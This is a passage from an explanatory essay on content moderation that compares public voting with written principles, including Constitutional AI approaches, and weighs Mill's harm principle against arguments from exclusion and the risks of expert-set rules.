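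The gap is larger for false news. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* reports that Democrats would remove a false headline 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Republicans saw removal as censorship 65% of the time and Democrats 29%. A platform that averaged the two parties' views would satisfy few people in either, and a shared ranking of harms would not determine how harmful a post must be to justify removal.

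### Principles that votes can't override

Before it collects any reactions, a platform can write down some principles, such as that dislike alone is never grounds for removal. Reports would then bring a post to a reviewer's attention, but the reviewer would have to identify a rule and a harm before removing it. In the example, the unpopular opinion would stay up whether 80 people condemned it or 80,000. This principle would not help anyone find the coded threat, so a second one might require reviewers to consult people who know the group concerned.

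Chatbot developers already use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a language model replaces human raters and judges answers by principles that people have chosen. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group outside the company chooses the principles, usually one that represents the public. In Coyne's terms, the model then extends the public's judgement instead of the designers'. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to extract principles from raters' past choices. This could reveal a hidden preference, but it could also turn a majority's dislike into a written rule.

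Public drafting has an advantage over voting on individual posts, because people must agree on a rule before they know whose posts it will remove. A religious majority that bans insults to religion, for instance, also restricts what its own members can say about other faiths. But an apparently neutral rule can still restrict mostly a minority. A ban on questioning any religion would barely affect believers, but it would stop atheists from expressing most of their views on religion. The public can also write bad rules, so some protections for minority views may have to be ones the public can't change either. Applying a principle can also introduce bias, because a language model's interpretation of a word such as "harmful" depends largely on the text it was trained on.

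### Harm, offence and exclusion

The case for limiting votes in this way draws heavily on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. On the usual reading, causing offence isn't enough. In Mill's example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the authorities may punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because there it is more likely to get someone hurt. Kozyreva and colleagues suggest that the principle could also justify limits on misinformation, since some of it makes people less willing to be vaccinated.

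Critics reply that speech can harm people by excluding them, even without a mob. Someone who reads every day that people like them are vermin may stop posting, even if no single post is a threat. Kennedy and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Mari Matsuda's work to argue also that treating a group as inferior can make it easier to deny its humanity and justify violence. Barnoy cites researchers who distinguish incivility, which is mostly rudeness, from intolerance, which attacks people's equal standing. In one study Barnoy cites, users reacted more negatively to intolerant comments than to uncivil ones.

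The argument from exclusion has merit, but majorities can use it too, for instance against critics of their religion. It helps to ask whether a post attacks people's standing or disputes their beliefs, although many posts do both. A platform can also restrict how critics act instead of what they argue, such as by stopping them from following a believer from thread to thread while still letting them make the same argument elsewhere.

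The experts who write these definitions have majority views and biases of their own. Kozyreva and colleagues describe the risk of leaving the rules to a few unelected people at profit-driven companies, and note that people with the power to judge truth may use it to suppress their opponents. Raters chosen because they agree with a company's staff are also likely to resemble that staff. A small group that disagrees with both the public and the experts may be no better off under expert rules than under a vote.

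Written rules have the advantage that people can read them, point to cases where a company has broken them, and demand changes. Coyne adds that it can be useful to keep responsibility with the company, so that somebody answers for the harm its system does. The danger is that a company will advertise its public consultation while keeping the real decisions for itself, and could then blame the public for choices its own staff made.
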